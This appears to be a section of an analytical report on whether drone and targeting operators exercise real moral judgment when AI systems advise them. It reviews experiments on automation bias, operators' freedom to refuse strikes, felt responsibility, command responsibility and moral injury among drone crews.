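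After each first answer, most participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change that answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 58 and 67 percent who gave way to the robot, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant and there was nothing to change. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it matched a participant's first answer about half the time. If nearly all the changes came in the other half, people changed their answers in roughly 46 percent of the rounds where the advice contradicted them. That would still leave a gap between the studies, but a much smaller one than between the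 original percentages.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly looked at how people's knowledge of AI affected their chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

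The curve is weaker support for this than it looks. Half the advice was right, so people who changed an answer may have been correcting a mistake. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there are few experts at the far end of the curve. The statistical models also explain very little of the variation in who switched. Skill at the task seems a more promising explanation. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers on 18 percent of an AI's suggestions, against more than 25 percent for those who got none right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

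Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, to make sure participants could have spotted a mistake. The table shows what happened in those rounds when the adviser was an AI.

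| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to follow wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept the first answer when the advice was right | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two pairs of figures for following wrong advice have different denominators. The lower pair, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, is the number of mistakes divided by all the rounds in the table, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this mistake. The higher pair is based only on rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles the rates, and is adjusted for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI. An armed force that wants to know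 how its officers would handle 100 wrong recommendations needs the higher pair. Cadets would change their answer to match about 8 of them, and the young civilians about 18.

Even the higher pair includes rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, so had no answer to change. If cadets got 77 percent of the easier aircraft right, as they had in practice, then wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer about 200 times. The cadets changed their answer in 20 of those cases, or about one in ten. This is the closest equivalent to the robot experiments, and the cadets did far better than the participants in those.

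The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds for both groups, and conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but this figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer. Correct advice should have appeared in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of the rounds with correct advice. If all of these were rejections, cadets must have got nearly nine in ten of the easier aircraft wrong on their first attempt, which is hard to believe after they got 77 percent right in practice. In most of the 229 rounds, the cadets probably already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The figures therefore do not measure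 how often either group rejected a correction it needed.

The evidence that the cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger, but the reason is uncertain. The cadets were much better at the task (the civilians got only 52 percent right in practice), but the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. The cadets had also taken courses on military technology and decision-making. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, whereas most civilians with a view agreed. But the civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, so the experiment can't show that West Point's teaching made the difference.

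Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser had been extensively tested. Whether that adviser was a person or a program made no significant difference. The comparable civilians responded about equally to tested and untested advisers. The cadets' behavior is close to what the third condition requires, because people who weigh advice should give more weight to a source with a better record.

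### Labels that made no difference

People may ignore the machine altogether if they can see the answer for themselves. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested this on trainee officers in Australia, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In 20-second video clips, a stranger appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone or a camera. The trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had text labels like those that object-recognition software adds, and some of these labels were wrong. The other clips had none.

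With 54 trainees and clear footage, the labels had no significant effect. Trainees made the correct decision in 78.6 percent of cases with correct labels, 78.2 percent with no labels and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them and tested another 27 trainees. These trainees made fewer correct decisions, but the labels still made no significant difference, and trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones. After related simulations, the Australian Army Research Centre had similarly noted that most researchers assume people will give a machine's data at least some weight, which may not be true.

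The trainees still often judged badly. In one set of clips, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. According to the researchers' statistical model, trainees who saw a man in uniform with a wrong label made the right decision about 94 percent of the time when he held a rifle, but only 32 percent of the time when he held the camera, which means they usually shot him. With blurred footage, the second figure fell to about 20 percent. Correct labels did not significantly help, and trainees remained highly confident in their decisions when they were wrong. They judged independently of the machine, as the third condition requires, but would have done better to follow its advice.

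The second round was also too small to rule out an effect. Each of the 27 trainees saw only six clips of each type. For one type, the model's estimate of correct decisions in a typical case was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to matter if real. The trainees thought the labels had influenced them more when the picture was poor. In 45 percent of answers about wrong labels on blurred footage, they reported a negative effect on their decision, compared with 34 percent for clear footage.

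Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after they noticed the first mistake. This may explain part of the result, because half the labels in the experiment were wrong. A trainee who catches an error in the second clip has good reason to ignore the labels in the remaining ten.

### Trusting people more than software

The largest military experiment seems to have found the opposite of the robot studies. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to Shereshevsky, participants approved strikes more readily when human analysts supplied the intelligence than when the software did. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.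 Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the assumption that operators rubber-stamp the machine's advice so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

That complaint is fair, and the sample is much closer to the people who approve strikes than a group of students is. But the study mainly measured which source people preferred. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan for personnel to assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts, to see whether they would defer more to one or the other. Someone can prefer human sources and still approve far too much of what software recommends. For example, an officer might approve 90 percent of bad strikes when an analyst proposes them and 80 percent when a program does. That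 officer would be warier of the program but would still let most of its mistakes through.

The officers' preference for the analysts was not necessarily a mistake, either. If they had no reason to think the software was at least as accurate, they were choosing between two uncertain sources. Preferring the analysts may even have been careful, since an analyst, unlike a program, has to answer for a mistake.

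*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates two reasons people might reject an algorithm. They may believe that it is less able than a person, or they may dislike using an algorithm regardless of its ability. Good evidence of reliability could change the belief but not the dislike.

The second Israeli experiment suggests that belief about ability played a large part, because the gap between human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, the strike scenarios in this experiment included three points of source data. If officers had simply disliked algorithms, three facts about a target should not have made much difference.

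The study's abstract describes this as more thoughtful evaluation of the machine's recommendations. That may be right, but a smaller gap between two sources does not by itself show better judgment. Details can help an officer notice thin evidence, or they can make a weak case look thorough. To find out which happened, researchers would need to attach convincing details to some strikes that ought to be refused and see whether approvals of those also rose.

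The same comment reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, their answers depended partly on a feeling that should not have mattered, whatever the source of the intelligence. An operator who does not defer to the machine's advice can therefore still fail the counterfactual test because of anger.

People do not always prefer human sources. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser had been tested extensively, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people might expect an untrained analyst to make more errors than a program still in testing. A general claim that people trust machines too much or too little will therefore be wrong for some combinations of adviser and task.

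### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they measured different things. The robot experiments counted how often people gave way when contradicted. The cadet study counted how often cadets adopted wrong advice, as a share of a larger number of rounds. The Australian study compared the accuracy of decisions with and without labels, and the Israeli one compared approval rates for two sources. Officers can approve fewer strikes from software than from analysts even if students give in to a robot, because nobody asked the students to choose between the robot and a human adviser.

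There are also real differences in behaviour, probably due in good part to uncertainty. People deferred most when they had only a fading memory to rely on. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers more often in harder rounds. Cadets who could compare a tail with a guide rarely gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice, and the Australian trainees, who watched a man for 20 seconds, seem to have mostly relied on what they saw. What people can check matters more here than how sure they feel, since the Australians felt sure about the camera too.

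Training may help in two ways. People who are good at a task have less reason to rely on someone else's answer, and people who understand how AI fails may ask how well a system has been tested. The cadets had both advantages, so their results can't show which mattered more. An armed force that lectures its operators on automation bias but gives them little practice at identifying targets may be neglecting the more useful training.

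High stakes do not reliably make people sceptical. The Israeli participants became warier of AI as the expected harm to civilians rose, but Holbrook's participants had just read about the deaths of children and still deferred to the machine. All the stakes were imaginary. A real strike might make operators more careful, or it might frighten them into accepting whichever answer seems safest to defend later, which could be the machine's.

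The experiments probably make operators look more independent than they would be at work, for three reasons. First, the cadets, the nine-country sample and Holbrook's participants all had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. A reviewer working from a ranked target list sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate one. The people who approved the strike on the school in Minab started from an entry in which it was listed as a military site.

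The second is how often the machine was wrong. In these experiments, random advice was wrong about half the time, so people who could check it had many chances to notice. A targeting system that is wrong once in 50 recommendations gives its users little practice at disagreeing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better machine can therefore make fewer mistakes overall while its human reviewer catches a smaller share of them. The Australian trainees lost their trust after seeing one error, but crews often don't find out that a strike was a mistake until months later, if at all.

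The third is omission, where people overlook what the software fails to flag. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice, and none of the other experiments measured it directly. Omission may be the more dangerous kind of error for civilians near a target. Few operators who could plainly see a child would fire because a label called the child a soldier, but they might more easily fail to look for a child because the estimate of civilian harm was zero.

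An assessor can use these differences to predict where a particular unit will defer, even before testing it with planted errors. In the case of the pickup truck, the crew can check the software's estimate that there are zero civilians nearby, but they may have to take its match with yesterday's truck on trust. For the estimate, the important question is whether anyone looked at the cab before reading it. For the match, it is whether the crew know how often the software has been wrong about similar trucks on similar roads. If they don't know, they have no basis for deciding how much weight 93 percent deserves, whether they accept the match or reject it.

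## Checking whether the operator can refuse and feels responsible

Suppose the crew watching the pickup truck have checked the cab, asked how often the software mistakes one truck for another, and decided that 93 percent is too low. Their judgment still makes no difference unless they can refuse the strike. They also need to regard the decision as their own. Psychologists have run experiments on this feeling of responsibility, but the evidence about refusal comes mostly from rules and a few veterans' accounts.

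### A duty to refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers are legally required to follow orders, but also to disobey illegal ones. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) add that refusing an illegal order takes considerable personal courage.

US military law favors obedience. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty was lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. A pilot must therefore refuse to fire on people who are obviously surrendering, but few doubtful strikes are so clearly illegal. The pilot in the pickup case sees a truck and a percentage, and may never have read the file that connects the truck to the mortar team. If the pilot refuses and the file proves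 sound, the pilot has disobeyed a lawful order.

The duty also doesn't cover strikes that are lawful but wrong. A commander might lawfully decide that killing a mortar team justifies some risk to a family nearby. An operator who thinks the risk is too high has no legal duty to refuse and no clear right to do so. Moral judgment has to cover such cases too, so training on unlawful orders is not enough to meet the fourth condition.

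A pilot can still decline to release the missile, but if the commander can give the target to another aircraft, refusing may end only that crew's part in the strike.

### What crews have said about refusing

Outsiders know little about how often crews refuse. Jevglevskaja and Galliott, in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, note that security rules stop crews from discussing the details of their work, and that critics have accused crew members of disloyalty for speaking publicly. Only a few have told their stories in detail, so writers on both sides of the debate keep citing the same people.

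The best evidence that drone crews do refuse comes from Lee's British crews, who regularly turned down shots under a rule of zero civilian casualties. But these pilots were following a standing order, which they could cite if soldiers on the ground complained. Refusing is harder when the rules allow the strike and the pilot has only a personal objection.

Michael Haas, a former US Air Force sensor operator, described pressure in the other direction, toward firing. When Haas was an instructor, a new student said he would act simply because people looked "up to no good". Haas ended the training flight, pulled the student out of the seat and failed him. *ex drone operator says program is good* (2016) reports that Haas's superiors then rebuked him. Haas also said that by the Obama years the attitude had become that firing a shot was meritorious, "circumstances be damned".

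If the account is accurate, an instructor tried to keep someone with poor judgment out of the loop and got into trouble for it. This report has no independent confirmation of the story, which Haas told at an event promoting a documentary critical of the drone programme. It concerns a training flight, not a refused strike. Haas did not claim he had been immune to the same attitude. In a profile that Socialist Viewpoint reprinted, he recalled that crews learned to think of targets "as just black blobs on a screen", and described the "psychological gymnastics" this involved.

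Jevglevskaja and Galliott report that Joseph Campo, a US Air Force colonel, interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members, and none thought the job was comparable to a computer game. They also cite an experienced pilot, identified as "Taylor", who trained 19-year-old recruits and worried that they might be less aware of the gravity of killing. Haas's student may have been unusual, but at least one other instructor had a similar concern.

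Brandon Bryant, another former sensor operator, recalled an order to fire on several insurgents even though they had made no attack on US troops, according to Truthdig's *Former Drone Pilot Talks Candidly About Attacks*. Such an order can be lawful, since the law of war allows attacks on enemy fighters who are not shooting at anyone. An operator troubled by a lawful order could not refuse it by citing the duty to disobey illegal orders.

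Pressure to fire can come from the soldiers a crew is supporting as well as from superiors. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *It’s very odd* (2014), Paul Rolfe, a former British sensor operator, recalled hearing the stress in those soldiers' voices. Someone who can hear soldiers under fire may find it very hard to ask for two more minutes. This pressure isn't improper, since the crew should weigh the soldiers' lives. But it can lead the crew to give too little weight to people they can't hear, such as a family in the next house.

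To check whether a unit's crews can refuse, an assessor needs actual cases. For each recent objection, it helps to know who raised it, what reason they gave, whether another crew carried out the strike anyway, and what happened to the objector's career. The assessor should separate objections about the target from technical ones about weather or a faulty laser. If a unit has hundreds of technical aborts and no recorded doubts about a target, its targets may all have been good, or its crews may have learned to present moral doubts as technical problems. The assessor can ask sensor operators about this in private, without the pilots.

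### Orders and the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Asking people about it directly is unreliable because they like to take credit and avoid blame, so psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move. Psychologists therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

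Orders weaken this effect. In an earlier experiment by Caspar's group, civilians could give another person a painful electric shock for money. They judged the delay to be 367 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 426 milliseconds when the experimenter gave them orders.

Caspar and colleagues also compared civilians with soldiers. In their first study, they recruited 80 young men in pairs, half of them first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and half civilian students. One man in each pair sat at a keyboard with keys marked "SHOCK" and "NO SHOCK". The other man received real shocks, and the man at the keyboard could see his hand twitch. In some rounds the man at the keyboard chose which key to press, and in others the experimenter told him. The two men later swapped roles.

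The civilians again showed a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely. The cadets' estimates did not differ significantly between choosing and obeying, and the data favoured "no difference" by about four to one. It made no difference whether an officer in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

Caspar and colleagues conclude that the cadets had a reduced sense of agency even when they were free to choose. This is hard to establish because the scoring compared each man's estimates with his own average, so a cadet who felt fully in charge both when choosing and when obeying might also have shown no difference. A safer conclusion is that choosing and obeying felt much the same to the cadets. That is still worrying, because they may one day have to refuse an order.

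A second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates, and 30 senior cadets who had trained as officers for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant. Like the civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed. The privates and first-year cadets again showed no significant difference between the two conditions. The researchers also recorded the brain's response to the tone, which they used as a sign of how fully people process the outcome of an action. This response was strong in senior cadets and weak in privates, whether they chose or obeyed.

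Caspar and colleagues suggest that teaching officers to answer for their actions may restore their sense of agency. If the same is true of drone crews, an enlisted sensor operator may feel less difference between choosing an action and obeying an order than the pilot, who is an officer, does.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through their training. The senior cadets also had master's degrees, while a private needs only an elementary school certificate. The researchers did check whether the academy simply kept the cadets who already had a strong sense of agency, but the first-year cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. This supports the training explanation, but it also suggests that the academy may lose some of the people most likely to see a decision as their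 own.

The experiments cannot show whether a strong sense of agency helps people refuse, because almost nobody disobeyed. Two participants in the first study withdrew when their turn came to give the shocks.

### Belgian cadets as drone operators

Researchers at the same academy later replaced the person giving orders with software giving advice. In a pilot experiment reported in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets played drone operators using a simple radar display. A white square marked an enemy, and each grey square marked ten friendly soldiers. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five friendly soldiers. If the cadet attacked, any group near the enemy had a 10 to 50 percent chance of dying, depending on its distance.

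For *n* soldiers who each face a probability *p* of dying in the attack, attacking costs fewer friendly lives on average when

*n* × *p* < 5

With 20 soldiers at a 40 percent risk, an attack would kill eight on average, so holding fire is better. The easy trials had either no enemy or an enemy with nobody nearby. The cadets did one block of trials with only basic help in judging distance, one with a scale showing the risk to friendly soldiers, and one with a yes-or-no recommendation based on the calculation above.

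After each block, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average was 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94.1 percent of trials with basic help and 95.8 percent with the recommendation, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the recommendation, the cadets seem to have mostly reached the same decisions as with basic help while feeling less responsible for them.

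Felt responsibility dropped with the risk scale even though the scale didn't recommend anything. Targeting software that only estimates civilian harm might therefore also make operators feel less responsible, even if the final decision is clearly theirs.

The team's main experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), again had cadets play drone operators. They made decisions with no AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. In the morally hard trials, where an enemy was present but an attack risked collateral damage, the AI's advice did influence the cadets' decisions. They felt less responsible with both AIs than with none. But intentional binding indicated a stronger sense of agency in the hard trials.

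The cadets felt a greater sense of agency in hard trials than in easy ones, and they felt less responsible with an AI than without one. Because these are different comparisons, a cadet could feel more in control of the hard decisions than the easy ones and still take less responsibility for all of them when an AI was involved.

The two measures can also diverge because they capture different things. Intentional binding reflects how closely a person connects pressing a key with the tone that follows. When people rate their responsibility, they consider who else was involved, what they were supposed to do, and how their answer will sound. An operator can feel strongly that they pressed the key and also believe that the computer told them to. The rating is closer to the fifth condition, but it is also the one people can adjust to look better.

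Neither result should carry much weight alone. In the pilot, intentional binding indicated a weaker sense of agency in hard trials, but Salatino and colleagues warned that a programming flaw might have mixed short and long delays unevenly across the types of trial. In the next experiment, it indicated a stronger sense of agency in hard trials. Felt responsibility fell with AI in both experiments.

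Felt responsibility fell again, but by less, in a third experiment. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers, who had either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. Felt responsibility averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was also slightly lower with 4 seconds (71) than with 15 (73). The drop with AI may have been smaller because participants rated each decision after seeing a picture of its result, whereas in the pilot they gave one rating for a whole block. An average of 69 is still high on a scale that starts at −100, so these participants still felt responsible for the decisions they made with AI.

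*Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar experiment in which some of the AI's advice was obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to choose the wrong and morally questionable option when the AI recommended it, and a shorter deadline did not make this worse. They again felt less responsible with the AI, but seemed to revise that feeling when it made a mistake. This suggests that people may take back responsibility for a decision once they notice that the advice is bad, which doesn't help with mistakes they miss.

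If software supplied the harm estimate, the people who built it share responsibility for the result, so an operator can be right to feel less responsible. The danger is that the operator also takes less care. In *strategic delegation of moral decisions to ai*, people divided money with someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less, and people who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. But they chose whether to use the AI, so some may have already wanted an excuse to give less. Drone crews usually don't choose their software, and in the Belgian pilot study the cadets' decisions were no worse when they felt less responsible.

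An assessor should therefore not treat a questionnaire score as proof of moral judgment, or a drop in the score as proof of its absence. It may be more useful to ask operators, soon after a simulated strike, to explain why it was right. Operators who talk about the men, the truck and the child have probably treated the decision as their own, but those who mention only the clearance and the confidence figure may not have.

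### A robot adviser that changed cadets' priorities

Advice can also change how people rank one life against another. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robots in the moral loop* with 62 US military cadets, after a three-month course in which each cadet had worked with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

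The cadets then had to choose who would die in an imaginary war. The five options ran from sacrificing all the soldiers and no civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians and no soldiers, with about 4 million. After making a first choice, each cadet read a recommendation from the assistant to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet made a final choice.

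After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. After the second, 28 of those 30 changed it again. The robot was about as persuasive as the person: 20 of 41 cadets changed their first answer when the robot advised them, and 10 of 21 did when the person advised them. Some cadets in the robot group wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but the group as a whole was no harder to persuade.

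Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values after a temporary influence. Sixteen of the 30 did end up where they had started. The researchers describe the other 14 as having made the new advice part of a lasting change, but judging by the totals, these cadets seem to have followed the latest advice, and the first recommendation had little remaining effect. Across all 62 cadets, 19 finished more protective of civilians than they began and only one finished less protective, so almost all of the 14 must have gone past their starting point in the direction of the second recommendation.

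The order of the advice makes this hard to interpret. Every cadet heard the case for fewer deaths first and the case for civilians second, and most had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start. To tell whether cadets were returning to their own values or just following the advice, the researchers would have needed one group that heard the recommendations in reverse order and another that answered three times with no advice.

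A good argument should sometimes change people's minds, but the cadets already had the death tolls, so the recommendations added no new information about the consequences. When an answer about millions of lives moves one way and then back within a single questionnaire, it seems to depend a good deal on which recommendation came last. A commander who reads only one recommendation before approving a strike never sees an opposing one that might reverse the decision.

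The cadets gave reasons of their own, such as the lower death toll or the duty of soldiers to bear the risks of war, and very few wrote that they were simply following the assistant. In the Belgian pilot study, cadets had made much the same decisions as before but felt less responsible for them. In this study, many cadets changed their decisions and explained the new ones as their own. The fifth condition is therefore no substitute for the third, because an operator can sincerely regard a judgment as their own when it mostly came from the machine.

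People may also resist some kinds of moral advice more than others. In a dissertation, Wolff found that AI advice swayed people's choices in moral dilemmas about as much as human advice did. Advice to respect a moral rule reliably influenced them, but advice to produce the best overall result had little effect. The cadets responded to both kinds, perhaps because they had worked with their adviser for three months.

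### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing, and they received much of the blame for the crash.

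Someone who approves strikes in name only could easily end up in this position. Suppose a reviewer gets 40 seconds per target, can't open the underlying intelligence, and knows that refusals annoy the commander. If a strike then hits a school, the log shows the reviewer's name and the time of approval. The reviewer is the easiest person to blame, despite having had almost no chance to prevent the mistake.

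In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes a "moral car wash" that can benefit leaders. They plead that they lacked knowledge or control, which concentrates accountability among their subordinates and dilutes it higher up.

The strikes described earlier fit this only partly, since McChrystal reprimanded some senior officers after Uruzgan and the Pentagon punished nobody after Kabul. An institution can evidently hold nobody responsible, as well as shift blame to lower ranks.

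Members of the public may hold a human less responsible for a decision when AI is more involved in it. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* reports an experiment in which 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 with low AI involvement to 3.87 with high involvement, while ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

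This counts against the idea that people will blame a machine's mistakes on the person working with it. But the scenarios with more AI also described a human with less authority, so readers had good reason to blame that person less. The readers also had no reputation to protect, unlike an air force or a software company after a disaster. An AI can't resign, go to prison or apologise to a family, so nobody has to bear any responsibility that people assign to it.

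The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about fully autonomous weapons. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* recounts his example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signaled that they want to surrender. Sparrow concluded that neither the programmer nor the commander could fairly be blamed for the machine's choice, and that the machine itself could not properly be punished. Adding a human approver appears to close this "responsibility gap", but an approver who had no real control would be the wrong person to blame.

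### Command responsibility

Filler replies that AI creates no such gap by itself. Weapons have never needed intentions of their own, because the intention belongs to the people who authorise force. Commanders who let software or subordinates carry out a task remain responsible for it. If a ship collides with another through negligence while its captain is asleep, the navy still relieves the captain of command. Filler argues that a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it is likewise no better than one who orders an attack based on an unverified report. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly concludes that responsibility stays with the people who delegate to a system and those who design it.

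This is a persuasive account of who should answer for a strike. It also means that commanders can't excuse themselves by saying nobody understood the system, because fielding such a system is itself blameworthy, whatever it does next. But "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in law. Commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The inspector general found no violation of the law of war in the Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians, so on that finding there was no crime and the doctrine did not apply. Filler's sleeping captain faces a broader standard, under which an officer can lose a command even if nobody committed a crime. An armed force can choose whether to apply that standard to a mistaken strike.

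Command responsibility is also not evidence that anybody judged a particular strike, since a commander may be fully answerable for 400 approvals that nobody had time to consider. Being answerable gives commanders a strong reason to change the arrangement, but only if they expect to face consequences.

Holding commanders responsible doesn't have to excuse the crew, because several people can each be fully responsible for the same death. Caspar's results for senior cadets are weak, but they suggest that training people to be accountable strengthens their sense of agency. It would be fairest to hold each person responsible for what they could see and change. An analyst can answer for reporting the child, a pilot for what was on the screen when the weapon was released, and a commander for the number of targets and the score at which the software recommends a strike.

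An assessor can test an arrangement by asking what each person named in the approval log could have done differently, with the information and time they had. Anyone who could not have done anything differently should not be listed as having approved the strike.

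## What moral injury shows about judgment, and what it does not

Operators who feel responsible for a death may suffer over it for years. When an interviewer asked Brandon Bryant, the former US sensor operator, whether he had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), he said his problem was "more moral injury" and described "a spiritual and mental price" for doing his job. People often cite such suffering to argue that drone crews do not treat killing as a video game, but it does not by itself prove that the crews exercised moral judgment.

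In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark describes moral injury as the result of a judgment that killers make about themselves. Even though other people may find a strike permissible under the usual rules of war, the operator can conclude that it betrayed a deep belief about how a good person behaves. This is a moral judgment about the strike, but the operator reaches it after the missile has landed, too late to change what happens to the people on the ground.

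### Moral injury and PTSD

PTSD is a psychiatric diagnosis that can follow exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence. Its symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, low mood and constant alertness. Doctors have mostly understood it as a response to fear. A Reaper crew in Nevada has little to fear from the people it watches, and Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* that drone operators often fall outside the diagnosis for that reason. This seems too strong, because the current American criteria also cover repeated or extreme exposure to the details of such events, including exposure through a screen if it is part of someone's job.

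Researchers disagree about what moral injury is, and it is not a diagnosis. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* (Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans. Shay thought the injury came from people in legitimate authority betraying "what's right". In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues proposed the wider definition that most researchers now use. Under it, people can suffer moral injury from doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or even learning about something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

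The wider definition covers people in very different positions. A sensor operator who guided a missile into a house with a child inside can have a moral injury. So can an analyst who watched the same video but may have had no say in the strike, and a pilot who believes that commanders lied about the target.

Surveys usually measure PTSD with a checklist. The version for US military personnel lists 17 symptoms, and people rate from 1 to 5 how much each has bothered them over the past month, so totals run from 17 to 85. Researchers count either everyone who scores 50 or more, or everyone with a required pattern of symptoms. Under the older criteria, that pattern was at least one symptom of intrusion, three of avoidance and two of arousal, each rated 3 or higher. A checklist can't replace an interview with a clinician, who might find another cause for the same symptoms.

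Moral injury is harder to measure. The nine questions of the Moral Injury Events Scale cover whether people have experienced things they see as wrongs or betrayals, so the scale measures exposure more than lasting harm. Two later military scales measure symptoms. *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury* (Woolley, 2025), a thesis by a Royal Air Force officer, says that one of these doesn't link the symptoms to a particular event, so a person's guilt might come from something else. The Moral Injury Outcome Scale, which Litz's group published in 2022, does, and Woolley considers it reliable. But Acampora and colleagues report that Litz still worries about scales that depend on people's own assessment of what happened and how it affected them.

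These scales can tell a researcher that an operator feels ashamed of a strike. They don't ask whether the operator considered refusing it.

### How many crew members are affected

The published figures for PTSD in drone crews look inconsistent, partly because researchers counted different things in different groups.

| Group | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 670 US Air Force operators, surveyed in 2010 | Checklist score of 50 or more | 5% |
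| 1,084 US Air Force operators, 2014 study | Pattern of symptoms on the same checklist | 4.3% |
| The same 1,084 operators | Checklist score of 50 or more | 1.6% |
| 715 US Air Force personnel who had seen a traumatic event, 2019 study | Pattern of symptoms on a newer checklist | 6.15% |
| 2,856 enlisted US Army drone operators, 2012–2014 | Diagnosis in official records | 3.26% |
| UK operators | Probable PTSD on a questionnaire | 0% |

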